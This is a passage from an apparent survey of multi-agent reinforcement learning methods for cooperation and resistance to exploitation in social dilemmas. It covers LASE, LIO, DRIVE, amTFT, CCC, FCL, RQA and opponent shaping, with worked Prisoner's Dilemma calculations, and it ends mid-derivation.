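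To set the shares, LASE estimates how much better off each co-player's latest action has made it. It learns a function Q that predicts its own future reward from what it sees and what every player does. It then compares the value of the actions that the players actually took with a baseline, in which co-player *j* might have done something else and everyone else's actions stay the same:

w<sub>ij</sub> = [Q(actual actions) − Σ<sub>a</sub> π̂<sub>j</sub>(a) Q(same actions, but *j* plays a)] / [(*N* − 1)(Q<sub>max</sub> − Q<sub>min</sub>)].

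Here π̂<sub>j</sub>(a) is the probability that LASE assigned to *j* choosing action a, and Q<sub>max</sub> and Q<sub>min</sub> are what the value would have been if *j* had chosen its most and least helpful actions. This kind of comparison is counterfactual, meaning that it involves actions *j* didn't take.

The weight is positive if co-player *j* did more for LASE than expected, and LASE sets negative weights to zero. A negative weight would mean taking reward from the co-player, which Kong and colleagues left out because it becomes complicated when the co-player is uncooperative. LASE therefore treats a hostile co-player no worse than an ordinary selfish learner would.

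LASE usually can't see its co-player's observation, so it estimates that observation to predict the co-player's actions. One network converts LASE's own observation into the estimate, and a second turns the estimate into action probabilities. The second network learns from LASE's own actions and environmental rewards, so it roughly represents what LASE would do in the co-player's position if it maximized only its own environmental reward. Training adjusts the estimated observation to make the predictions match the co-player's actual actions, with a small penalty for departing too far from LASE's own observation.

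Kong and colleagues also tried removing the first network and treating all of a co-player's actions as equally likely. This version's total rewards were only slightly worse, but it gave away more. In the Coin Game, for example, the average weight rose from 0.222 to 0.343.

### A weight that rewards surprise

Kong and colleagues use a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs R = 1, S = −0.2, T = 1.2 and P = 0. To see how the weight works, we can use single-round payoffs in place of Q and assume that LASE cooperates.

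If LASE estimates a 50% chance that the co-player will cooperate, the expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.4. When the co-player cooperates, LASE gets 1, which is 0.6 more than expected. The co-player's best and worst actions differ by 1.2 in their value to LASE, so the weight is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. If the estimated chance of cooperation were 90%, the expected value would be 0.88 and the weight only 0.12/1.2 = 0.1. If the co-player defects, LASE gets less than expected and gives nothing.

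In their appendix, Kong and colleagues show that whenever there are two actions, the weight after the co-player cooperates is one minus the expected probability of cooperation. They compare this to the special pleasure people take in getting help from someone who seemed unkind. Awkwardly, the rule gives nothing to a co-player that LASE fully expects to cooperate, an implication they don't draw. If LASE's predictions are accurate, a co-player that cooperates with probability *q* receives an average weight of *q*(1 − *q*).

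| How often the co-player cooperates | Weight when it cooperates | Average weight over all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Never** | n/a | 0 |
| **Half the time** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **90% of the time** | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| **Always** | 0 | 0 |

Kong and colleagues put one LASE agent in Cleanup with three scripted players, one of which always cleaned, one always went for apples and one moved at random. LASE gave the largest share to the cleaner, a smaller one to the random player and the smallest to the apple-gatherer. This differs from the reasoning above, which implies that a random player should receive more than a reliable partner.

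One possible explanation is that errors in LASE's predictions helped. The network behind them learns from selfish rewards, and a selfish player would rarely clean, so a dedicated cleaner may keep cleaning more than LASE predicts. If so, better predictions would reduce the gifts to reliable helpers. A further experiment weakly supports this. When the researchers gave LASE its co-players' true observations, the average weight fell from 0.346 to 0.295 in Cleanup and from 0.222 to 0.193 in the Coin Game.

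The formula also implies a limit on cooperation. Suppose two LASE agents without memory both cooperate with probability *p* and predict each other accurately. With these payoffs, the update rule in the appendix raises *p* at a rate proportional to 1 − 1.2*p*, which falls to zero when *p* is about 0.83. Above that value, each agent expects so much cooperation that its gifts no longer outweigh the temptation to defect.

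### What LASE achieved

In the experiment, the agents could see the previous round, and both ended up cooperating with a probability of about 0.93. Selfish learners in the same game both came to defect and earned nothing.

LASE also came close to the maximum total in two four-player games. One was the sequential Stag Hunt. The other was a Snowdrift game, in which clearing a pile of snow gives every player 6 points and costs the player who clears it 4, so each player would rather wait for somebody else to do the work. In Cleanup and the Coin Game, LASE avoided the collapse that selfish learners suffered, though agents trained on a team reward earned more in total. A larger Cleanup with eight players produced these totals:

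| Method | Total reward |
|---|---|
| **LASE** | 56.5 |
| **Inequity aversion** | 20.8 |
| **Selfish learners** | 0.1 |

In the four-player Cleanup run that Kong and colleagues examine, one agent did all the cleaning and picked no apples. The other three gave it more reward than they gave each other, which narrowed the gap in rewards. LASE scored 0.802 out of 1 for equality, compared with 0.496 for team reward. The LASE figure seems to include gifts, because a group of four in which one member gets nothing can't score above 0.75. The comparison with team reward is informative, but high equality alone doesn't show success, since selfish learners scored 0.824 in the same game when they had hardly any reward to divide.

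In the experiment most relevant to self-protection, Kong and colleagues placed a single LASE agent among three selfish learners in Cleanup, then did the same with a single team-reward agent. Both raised the group's total reward to a similar level. The team-reward agent ended up doing all the cleaning and got no apples. The LASE agent's gifts led one of the selfish learners to clean, which left LASE free to pick apples. The other two selfish learners also picked apples, without sharing any reward with the cleaner.

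Four selfish learners earn almost nothing in this game, so LASE did better than another selfish learner would have done in its place. This is good evidence that a conditional altruist can survive among selfish co-players, but weaker evidence of how LASE would do against a co-player that sets out to exploit it.

Kong and colleagues ran part of one of the three tests of self-protection. Their experiment with a scripted defector resembles the fixed-defector test, but they report only the weight LASE gave the defector, not how LASE's earnings compared with those of a defector in the same position. A low weight limits only what the defector gains through gifts, and it can still eat the apples that grow because LASE cleans. They did not run the trained-exploiter test, which requires training a learner against a frozen LASE agent. In their experiment with selfish learners, LASE was learning too.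 They also did not run the incentive test, which requires replacing one member of a LASE group with a selfish agent and comparing what the selfish agent earns with what the replaced member earned.

### Fines for defectors

Withholding gifts does not penalize a defector that does well without them. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with LASE, describes agents that learn which of a co-player's actions would harm them most and punish the co-player for those actions in proportion to the harm. Punishing lowers the agent's own reward by as much as the target's, so the agent tracks whether punishment reduces defection and punishes less often if it does not.

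The researchers tested one such agent against scripted co-players in the Stag Hunt and in a public goods game, where players decide whether to pay into a shared pot. The agent left cooperators alone and punished constant defectors often at first, then less. A version that never cut back did equally well with agents of its own kind, where there was little defection to punish, but kept spending on fines that had no effect on the scripted defectors.

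Cutting back on fines keeps the punisher from wasting reward on them, but it also lets a co-player escape the fines by ignoring them for long enough. A designer who knew this would have a reason to build an agent that keeps defecting despite the fines, and the incentive test checks for this weakness. Tang and colleagues leave open how punishment might work together with rewards such as gifts.

### When the payer exploits the recipient

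So far the danger has been that a co-player takes gifts and gives too little back. But the giver can also offer too small a reward for the help it gets.

LASE itself could do this. Suppose it plays the game with payoffs 1, −0.2, 1.2 and 0 against a selfish learner that never gives gifts, again with no memory and accurate predictions. LASE earns more by defecting whatever the learner does, so it learns to defect. Its gifts still induce the learner to cooperate about 83% of the time, the rate at which the gift after each cooperative move is 0.2, just enough to cover the learner's loss from cooperating with a defector. LASE averages 0.83 per round and the learner gets 0, whereas mutual cooperation would have given them 1 each. These figures are calculated from the formula, but LASE behaved similarly among the selfish learners in Cleanup, where it rewarded others for cleaning and did not clean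 itself.

Experiments show the same thing happening with an earlier method. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, introduced LIO, an agent that learns how much to pay its co-players for each action. The effect of a payment appears only after the recipient has learned from it, often many episodes later. Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble connecting the two, so LIO takes the recipient's learning into account:

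1. The agents play an episode, and each recipient updates its policy using its environmental reward plus the payments.
2. The agents play again with their new policies.
3. LIO calculates how a change in its payments would have altered the recipients' updates, and through them its own environmental reward in the second episode. It adjusts the payments to increase that reward, minus a charge for the amount it paid.

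Unlike LASE, LIO doesn't subtract the rewards an agent gives from the reward its policy learns from. The penalty for giving affects only the part of LIO that decides how much to give. Kong and colleagues object that adding reward in this way partly changes the game.

LIO worked well when every agent used it. In the Escape Room, a game that Yang and colleagues designed, one player must pull a lever and lose 1 point so that another can leave through a door and gain 10. Selfish learners never succeeded, and learners with an added "give reward" action succeeded only in some runs. Pairs of LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9. In a two-player Cleanup, one LIO agent learned to clean while the other picked the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

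The result was different when Yang and colleagues paired LIO with an ordinary selfish learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. LIO paid the learner to cooperate while defecting itself. Their environmental rewards added up to about −3, and the learner bore nearly all of that loss. A payment slightly above 1 is enough to make cooperating worthwhile for the learner, but would leave it barely better off than under mutual defection. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to stop agents from using payments to exploit others.

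*Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, proposes a measure of exploitation. An agent's exploitation is the amount by which its earnings, including payments, fall short of what it would have earned as an independent selfish learner, or zero if there is no shortfall. This standard is lenient because an agent that gets almost none of the gains from cooperation still counts as unexploited if it does no worse than it would have done learning independently.

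In Chelărescu's experiment, one LIO agent exploited another. Chelărescu lowered the reward for leaving the Escape Room from 10 to 1.1, so that independent learners would stay where they were and score 0. When two LIO agents played, one learned to pull the lever because the other rewarded it for doing so. The other then stopped giving the reward, and the first kept pulling the lever at a loss.

Chelărescu next gave the agents an action that rejects rewards sent by the other agent. This stopped the exploitation but also ended the cooperation, and both agents went back to scoring 0. The setting made a fair deal unusually hard to find. An agent loses 1 by pulling the lever and earns 1.1 by leaving, so both agents gain only if the reward transferred is between 1 and 1.1. A larger reward for leaving might have made agreement easier.

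In the thesis's Cleanup experiment, the agent that picked apples paid the cleaner and finished at −60, while the cleaner finished at +100. Independent learners earned about 5 each. Whenever the payer tried to reduce its payments, the cleaner stopped working. A right to reject payments wouldn't have helped the payer, because it was paying too much.

### Payments when the scale of rewards changes

An agent that has learned how much reward to give others can get the amount wrong when the size of the game's payoffs changes. Yang and colleagues capped the rewards LIO could give at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If every payoff became ten times as large, the recipient would get 10 less from cooperating with a defector than from defecting, and no reward within the cap would make up the difference.

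Altmann, Phan and colleagues tested LIO while rescaling or shifting rewards during training (*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, 2026). Cooperation declined markedly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player Coin Game and a twelve-player Harvest, but not in a four-player Coin Game. This sensitivity to reward changes may help explain why LIO did poorly in all four of Kong and colleagues' larger games, despite its success in the original experiments. Kong and colleagues say that the scale of the rewards LIO agents give each other must be set by hand for each environment.

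Altmann and colleagues propose an alternative, DRIVE, which has no incentive scale to set. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the reported reward. The agent adds the lowest reply it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it has sent from its own reward.

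When the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and one player has been exploited in every round so far, the defector announces 5 and the victim replies 0 − 5 = −5. This swaps their payoffs, leaving the defector with 0 and the victim with 5. Cooperating is now better for each player whatever the other does. The same holds if all the payoffs are multiplied by a positive number or raised by a constant. In the experiments, DRIVE kept its level of cooperation under most of the reward changes, and dipped only when a change briefly shrank the rewards to almost zero.

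An occasional defector is penalized less. If the victim's average is still 3, it replies 3 − 5 = −2, and the defector keeps 3, which is what it would have earned by cooperating. Altmann and colleagues used averages so that agents would respond to sustained exploitation and not to a single unlucky round.

DRIVE's serious weakness is that it relies on defectors to announce their own rewards. Altmann and colleagues show in their appendix that a defector that never does so keeps its full reward of 5 and leaves its victim with 0. They argue that such an agent also gives up the benefits of the exchange, but in their two-player example those benefits are smaller than the penalty it avoids. DRIVE would need something outside the agents to make the transfers binding. LASE is safer in this respect because it judges co-players by their effect on its own expected reward and doesn't rely on them to be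 honest.

### Could a co-player fake friendliness?

LASE gives rewards only for actions that are helpful according to its value estimates, so a co-player can't collect gifts merely by signalling good intentions. This rules out the simplest kind of deception, but a selfish co-player could still help just enough to keep receiving gifts.

The two-action game gives an idea of how much this might earn. Suppose a LASE agent has learned to cooperate and its policy is then frozen, so that it cooperates in every round. Its gift weights continue to adjust, and its predictions are accurate. With the payoffs 1, −0.2, 1.2 and 0, the average results per round, including gifts, are these:

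| How often the co-player cooperates | Co-player's payoff | LASE's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Always** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **40% of the time** | 1.36 | 0.04 |
| **Never** | 1.20 | −0.20 |

The co-player does best by cooperating 40% of the time. It then gains more than a constant defector, because it exploits LASE in most rounds and receives a large gift whenever it unexpectedly cooperates. Setting the weight to zero after each defection doesn't prevent this, since the next cooperative move earns another gift.

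These figures assume that LASE ignores the previous round. The trained agents could see it, and might have learned to answer defection with defection. LASE can also defend itself if it keeps learning, because its own reward pushes it towards defecting against a co-player that gives nothing back. The mixed strategy then becomes much less profitable. The co-player's best option is to cooperate about 42% of the time, which gives each of them about 0.21. This protects LASE from the worst losses, but both agents lose most of the benefit of cooperation.

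Small favours can also earn a co-player a share of LASE's reward. The formula divides a co-player's contribution by the difference in LASE's expected reward between the co-player's best and worst actions, so the weight doesn't depend on how much is at stake. A co-player whose choice affects LASE's expected reward by 0.01 can get the same weight as one whose choice affects it by 10. Refraining from harm counts too, so a player that often takes LASE's coins can earn a share of LASE's reward when it leaves one alone.

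Learned rewards have a related weakness, which Yang and colleagues found when they tested a LIO agent with scripted partners in Cleanup. For most of its training, the agent gave much larger rewards for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes, it was rewarding misses too. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent had forgotten the difference because its regular partner no longer missed. A new partner could then have collected rewards by firing the beam without cleaning anything.

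## Reciprocity: cooperating with cooperators and answering defection

A co-player can exploit an agent that has built-in concern for it or gives it gifts. A selfish agent can't be exploited in these ways, and it can still cooperate safely if it answers defection with defection. On this view, the agent's protection comes from its strategy. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) argue in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* that agents with built-in concern can limit the harm they themselves cause but can't regulate less generous co-players. Reciprocity gives them a way to do so.

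Tit-for-tat is the classic example of reciprocity. *The evolution of cooperation* (Axelrod and Hamilton, 1981) used a computer tournament and an evolutionary model to show that reciprocity can get started among defectors, do well alongside many other strategies and resist invasion once established.

### When cooperating with tit-for-tat pays

Players who don't know when their game will end have a reason to protect the relationship, which Axelrod (2000) calls the "shadow of the future". The discount factor δ measures how much future rounds matter to them. A point in the next round is worth δ points now, either because players are impatient or because another round follows only with probability δ.

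Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on what its co-player has just done, so a selfish co-player needs to compare just three plans. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, they are worth:

- always cooperate: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- always defect: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)
- alternate, starting with a defection: 5 + 0 + 5δ² + … = 5/(1 − δ²)

Against tit-for-tat, cooperating is at least as good as constant defection when δ ≥ 1/2, and at least as good as alternating when δ ≥ 2/3. Cooperation is therefore a best response when δ ≥ 2/3, which means the game lasts at least three rounds on average. For other payoffs, δ must be at least as large as both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S).

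The same figure of 2/3 appeared earlier as the weight an agent had to put on a cooperator's reward before it would cooperate. The figures match because both come from weighing a gain of 2 points against a loss of 3. A player who defects once on a cooperator gains 2 points, and its partner loses 3. An agent with built-in concern holds back because it counts part of that loss as its own. Against tit-for-tat, a selfish player holds back because it will lose 3 points itself in the next round, when it has to cooperate with a defecting partner to restore mutual cooperation.

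Learners don't reliably find this strategy on their own. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) proves, for a restricted family of strategies, that learning moves every agent towards tit-for-tat if the starting population is reciprocal enough. Under a different starting condition, every agent moves towards constant defection. Several research groups have therefore built reciprocity into their agents.

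### Punishing a co-player for what it gained

The Coin Game has no move labelled "defect" for an agent to copy. Lerer and Peysakhovich designed an agent called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which switches between two complete policies. They train both policies beforehand by having agents play each other. Agents that learn from their own rewards produce a defecting policy, and agents that learn from the sum of both rewards produce a cooperative one. When amTFT meets a new co-player, it proceeds as follows:

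1. It starts with the cooperative policy.
2. At each step, it compares the co-player's action with the one the cooperative policy would have chosen. If they differ, it simulates the game many times from each action, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the co-player's average reward is its "debit" for that step.
3. It adds up the debits. When the total passes a threshold, it calculates how many steps of defection would cost the co-player more than the total, multiplied by a safety factor.
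4. It defects for that many steps, clears the debit and returns to cooperation.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a co-player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 points. If the safety factor is 1.5, the punishment must reduce the co-player's payoff by more than 3 points. With δ = 0.9, the co-player loses 2 points from one round of mutual defection and 3.8 from two, so amTFT defects for two rounds.

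Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that even a fully informed co-player does best by cooperating whenever amTFT is cooperating, if mutual cooperation is worth sufficiently more than mutual defection. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, their condition is δ > 1/2. The threshold for tit-for-tat is 2/3 because a co-player can end tit-for-tat's punishment after one round, whereas amTFT can punish for as long as necessary.

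The Coin Game results were as follows:

| Agent | Agent's score against a defector | Co-player's score if it cooperates | Co-player's score if it defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | −56 | 68 | 109 |
| **amTFT** | −14 | 65 | 32 |
| **Always defect** | 2 | −56 | 2 |

Against a defector, amTFT lost 16 points compared with defecting throughout, while a pure cooperator lost 58. amTFT inevitably loses some points because it returns to cooperating after each punishment, which gives the defector another chance. Two amTFT agents scored 63 each, close to the 68 of two pure cooperators.

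Measuring the co-player's gain was essential. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a strategy that switched permanently to defection the first time its co-player chose an unexpected action. Two such agents scored only 2 each, no better than two defectors, because they treated harmless differences in play as defection.

amTFT also passed a trained-exploiter test in the Coin Game. A selfish learner facing a frozen amTFT agent learned to cooperate, and both earned more than when a learner faced a frozen defector. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried to repeat the test in a version of the video game Pong, but their learning algorithm was unstable under the settings the test required.

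### Judging by results alone

amTFT needs to see its co-player's actions and predict their consequences. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, designed a simpler agent, CCC, that looks only at its own rewards. They illustrate the need for it with Fishery, a game in which two players live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point, but they mature as they swim to the other side, where they are worth 3. Cooperating means letting the young fish go.

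CCC uses the same kinds of cooperative and defecting policies as amTFT. It cooperates while its average reward is above a threshold, and defects otherwise:

threshold = (1 − λ) × (reward when both cooperate) + λ × (reward when a cooperator meets a defector).

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. CCC estimates both rewards by simulating games. For mutual cooperation, it uses a low estimate, such as the level that 90% of simulated games exceed, so that ordinary bad luck doesn't trigger defection.

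Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two long-run results for games in which average rewards don't depend on the starting position. If the co-player always cooperates, both players end up with the rewards of mutual cooperation. If the co-player keeps CCC's average reward below the threshold, the co-player earns no more than it would under mutual defection.

These results don't rule out exploitation by a co-player that defects rarely, though the leniency setting λ limits how much it can gain. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and λ = 0.05, the threshold is 2.85. A co-player could defect in almost 5% of rounds without pushing CCC's average payoff below it, earning about 3.1 per round while CCC earns about 2.85.

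Peysakhovich and Lerer compared CCC with amTFT in a Pong game where a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. They also created a risky version, in which the player who is scored on loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The average loss is still 2 points, but losses are rare and large. The table gives each agent's safety score, as defined earlier, and its incentive, which is how much more a co-player earns by cooperating than by defecting.

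| Agent | Safety, ordinary Pong | Incentive, ordinary Pong | Safety, risky Pong | Incentive, risky Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | −18.4 | −12.3 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| **CCC** | −4.6 | 3.3 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| **amTFT** | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, CCC did about as well as amTFT with much less computation. In the risky version, CCC detected the defector too late, because a defector scores ten points on average before the first loss appears in CCC's rewards, and the games lasted only 1,000 steps. amTFT still protected against defectors because it calculates the expected harm as soon as the co-player acts.

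### Learning to match a co-player

Both of these agents choose between full cooperation and full defection. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) introduces agents that match degrees of cooperation and trains them without any policies prepared in advance. The experiments combine a selfish learner, the "innovator", with one or more "imitators".

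Each imitator learns a "niceness network" that estimates how much each of the innovator's actions raises or lowers the imitator's own future reward. The imitator adds up these estimates, with older actions counting 5% less at each step, to get a niceness score for the innovator. It then uses the same network to score its own actions. Its penalty is the squared difference between the two scores, scaled to keep it in proportion to the game's rewards. The imitator therefore loses reward if it is either nicer or less nice than the innovator.

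Because the network learns only from the innovator's behaviour, it gives poor estimates for actions the innovator rarely takes. Eccles and colleagues added a second penalty to discourage such actions. They also tested imitators with a hand-written measure of niceness, such as how many pieces of waste a player had recently cleaned.

In the Coin Game, the network learned a sensible measure, with average scores of −0.35 for taking the imitator's coins and about zero for taking the innovator's own coins. In five-player Cleanup and Harvest, groups with one innovator and four imitators earned much more than groups of selfish learners. When Eccles and colleagues took a cooperative innovator from Cleanup and trained several copies of it further without imitators, cooperation quickly declined. This is good evidence that the innovator had been cooperating because the imitators responded to it.

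There is less evidence on self-protection. The innovators were selfish but still learning, and Eccles and colleagues didn't test the imitators against a constant defector or train a new exploiter against frozen imitators. The imitators also induced less cooperation in the Coin Game than amTFT had. Eccles and colleagues suggest that switching between two distinct policies, as amTFT does, gives a learner a clearer signal than gradual adjustment.

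Zhou and colleagues' agent, the Reciprocator, instead keeps a running balance of how much its co-player has helped or harmed it, minus how much it has helped or harmed the co-player. At each step, it receives a bonus equal to this balance multiplied by the effect of its current action on the co-player. The bonus therefore rewards it for helping the co-player when the balance is positive and for doing harm when the balance is negative.

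In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two naive learners averaged −1.98 when they played each other. When a Reciprocator played a naive learner, the Reciprocator averaged −1.03 and the learner −1.06, both close to the −1 of mutual cooperation. But the Reciprocator's account of help has the same weakness as LASE's gifts, since it measures help against what the agent expected. In a version where the agents learned from sampled rounds, the naive learner became predictable and its measured influence fell towards zero. The Reciprocator then started exploiting it, and returned to cooperation only after the learner began to defect more often.

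### Retaliating for long enough

Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, designed an algorithm, FCL, that learns how to cooperate and how to retaliate while it plays. It covers repeated games in which all players have the same opportunities. FCL learns three kinds of value estimate: what the group earns by cooperating, the most each player could gain by defecting, and what each player could still earn if everyone else tried to minimise its reward. After a defection, the FCL agents retaliate together for

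K = (V<sup>d</sup> − V<sup>c</sup>)/(V<sup>c</sup> − V<sup>r</sup>)

repetitions of the game, rounded up. Here V<sup>d</sup>, V<sup>c</sup> and V<sup>r</sup> are the defector's payoffs from defecting, cooperating and suffering retaliation. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, K = (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1. A co-player that defects once and then suffers one round of retaliation averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3, exactly what it would have earned by cooperating. Jacq and colleagues found that adding one more round of retaliation made FCL significantly more robust, and in this example it cuts the defector's average to 2.33.

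FCL is designed to meet the incentive test. Jacq and colleagues prove that if everyone else uses it, no single player can raise its long-run average reward by choosing a different algorithm. They tested two common selfish learning algorithms in four matrix games and four grid games, and neither ever scored more against FCL agents than another FCL agent did. In a three-player game where each player could share a cake equally or try to grab half of it, one of the selfish algorithms learned to share with two FCL agents.

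The protection depends on demanding conditions. Every player's actions and rewards must be visible, and the FCL agents must tell each other when they are exploring, so that they don't mistake a random trial for a defection. The proof also covers only one defector at a time.

### Reciprocity from one's own rewards

The most recent design drops the need to see anyone else's rewards. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, describe an agent, RQA, that estimates how its co-player is doing by imagining itself in the co-player's place. It observes the state of the game, both players' actions and its own reward. From these it learns Q(s, x, y), the future reward it can expect in state s if it plays x and its co-player plays y. It also learns to predict the co-player's reply to each of its own possible actions, written ŷ(x). The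 cooperative policy learns from an augmented value:

Q<sup>C</sup>(s, x, y) = Q(s, x, y) + *a* Q(s, ŷ(x), x).

The added term is what the agent calculates it would earn if the two players swapped roles, with the agent taking the action it expects from its co-player and the co-player taking the agent's. A defecting policy learns from the same formula with this term subtracted, so it is trained to make the co-player worse off as well as to earn reward for itself.

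By itself, the cooperative policy is another form of fixed concern for others. In Morri and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, the thresholds from the earlier analysis imply that an agent with a weight *a* above 1/3 cooperates even with defectors. The cooperative policy accordingly did poorly against a selfish learner, earning 0.7 per round while the learner earned 3.7.

RQA protects itself by switching between the policies. At each step, it compares the value of its co-player's action with the value it would have expected if the co-player had followed RQA's own cooperative policy. It keeps a running total of the shortfalls, which good behaviour can reduce but not push below zero. When the total passes a threshold, RQA uses the defecting policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again. Unlike amTFT, it doesn't calculate how long the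 punishment must last to outweigh the gain from defecting, so the designer has to choose a suitable length.

Morri and colleagues tested the switching agent with a selfish learner in three matrix games. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other player receives the lower number minus 2. The table gives the pair's total reward.

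| Game | Best possible | Two selfish learners | Learner with frozen RQA | Learner with RQA still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| **Traveler's Dilemma** | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

The frozen version is effectively a trained-exploiter test, and RQA clearly passed it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A total of 5.99 requires both players to cooperate almost all the time, which leaves hardly any room for exploitation. Morri and colleagues used a learning algorithm that had been among the least cooperative in their earlier experiments, but they didn't test RQA against agents designed to influence its learning.

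RQA is restricted to two players because reciprocity is unambiguous there. Any defection must have come from the other player, and punishment affects only that player. In a larger group, an agent that stops cleaning to punish one free rider also harms everyone who helped.

### Deciding what counts as cooperation

A critic can object that reciprocity only shifts the difficulty to recognising defection, which an agent must do before it can respond. Lerer and Peysakhovich define cooperation as maximising the players' total reward, and assume that any two ways of doing so are compatible. Eccles and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in Cleanup, where the highest total reward requires some players to clean while others eat. Two agents that each expect the other to clean could both detect a defection and start punishing each other.

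Tit-for-tat still requires defining cooperation and defection when agents negotiate in language. Piche and colleagues wrote a tit-for-tat prompt for language models that negotiate over ten coins after each has received a hand in a version of rock-paper-scissors. The prompt defined cooperation as being honest about one's hand and letting the player who values the coins more take all ten, and defection as lying about one's hand and claiming all ten.

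One approach is to agree first on a standard for cooperation. *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) describes agents that follow a plan maximising a chosen measure of the group's welfare, and punish co-players that they infer are departing from it. These agents cooperated with each other in two sequential social dilemmas and avoided exploitation by defecting learners. The approach works well when one designer, or several cooperating designers, can choose the measure, but an unknown co-player may use a different standard of fairness.

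The other reply is to learn the standard from experience, as the imitators and RQA do. Learning works when defection does direct harm, such as taking a coin that costs the co-player 2 points. It also relies on the players being alike, because both methods judge one player's situation using estimates learned from the other's. RQA still reached the best total when Morri and colleagues gave the two players different payoffs, but both players had the same actions and ranked the outcomes in the same order.

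A learned standard is less useful when players need to divide work. Morri and colleagues tested RQA in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup in which players can temporarily disable each other with a beam. Two selfish learners earned 14 in total, a selfish learner and the switching agent earned 16, and a selfish learner and the purely cooperative agent earned 18. Results varied a lot between runs, so the ranking is uncertain. But the switching agent tried to fire the beam about twice as often as the purely cooperative one, and disabling a co-player also stops it from cleaning.

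### Short games and weak punishments

Reciprocity can also deter defection only if future punishment matters enough, so it can't work in a single meeting. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a co-player can always secure at least 1 point per round by defecting, so even permanent retaliation can't deter it if the discount factor δ is below 1/2.

Punishment can also be too mild. If mutual defection gives each player 2.9 instead of 1, each round of retaliation lowers a defector's payoff by only 0.1, so FCL's formula requires 20 rounds to cancel a gain of 2. The discount factor must then be at least 0.95, which corresponds to an average game of about 21 rounds.

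Better detection partly solves this problem. amTFT's results in risky Pong show that an agent can protect itself in a fairly short game if it judges actions by their expected effects instead of waiting for losses. Harsher retaliation can also help, which is one reason to give an agent a policy that actively lowers its co-player's reward. But no policy can push a competent co-player below its security value, and harsher retaliation does more damage when the agent mistakes an accident for a defection.

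## Shaping: influencing what the co-player learns

Reciprocity works only if the co-player notices that defecting brings punishment and changes its behaviour. Tit-for-tat and amTFT leave the co-player to discover this itself. An agent that knows its co-player is learning can also choose its actions to influence what the co-player learns next. If this succeeds, the co-player learns that cooperating earns it the most reward. Researchers usually call this approach opponent shaping, although the co-player need not be an opponent.

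Even a purely selfish agent has reason to use shaping, because it earns more reward when its co-player has learned to cooperate than to defect. But a selfish agent has no reason to stop at a fair division, so shaping can produce either cooperation or exploitation.

### LOLA: looking one update ahead

Where a naive learner treats the co-player's parameters θ² as fixed, the rule that Foerster and colleagues proposed, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), assumes that the co-player is about to take one naive learning step of size η:

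Δθ² = η ∇<sub>θ²</sub> V²(θ¹, θ²).

LOLA improves V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), the return it expects after that step. The step depends on θ¹, since the co-player learns from how the agent behaves, so LOLA can calculate how a change in its own policy would redirect the co-player's learning. Its update is

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇<sub>θ¹</sub> V¹ + δη (∇<sub>θ²</sub> V¹)<sup>T</sup> ∇<sub>θ¹</sub>∇<sub>θ²</sub> V².

Without the last term, this is the naive update. The last term multiplies how much the agent would gain from each change in the co-player's policy by how strongly the agent's own policy influences that change.

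Shaping works only if the agent can respond to what the co-player does. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no memory, the co-player gains 1 + *p* on average by defecting instead of cooperating, where *p* is the agent's probability of cooperating. The agent can reduce that gain only by cooperating less, so LOLA would learn to defect faster than a naive learner.

Now let the agent cooperate with probability *x* after the co-player cooperates and *y* after it defects, while the co-player cooperates with a fixed probability *q*. The co-player's long-run payoff then changes with *q* at the rate

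(*x* − *y*)(4 − 2*q*) − 1 − *y*.

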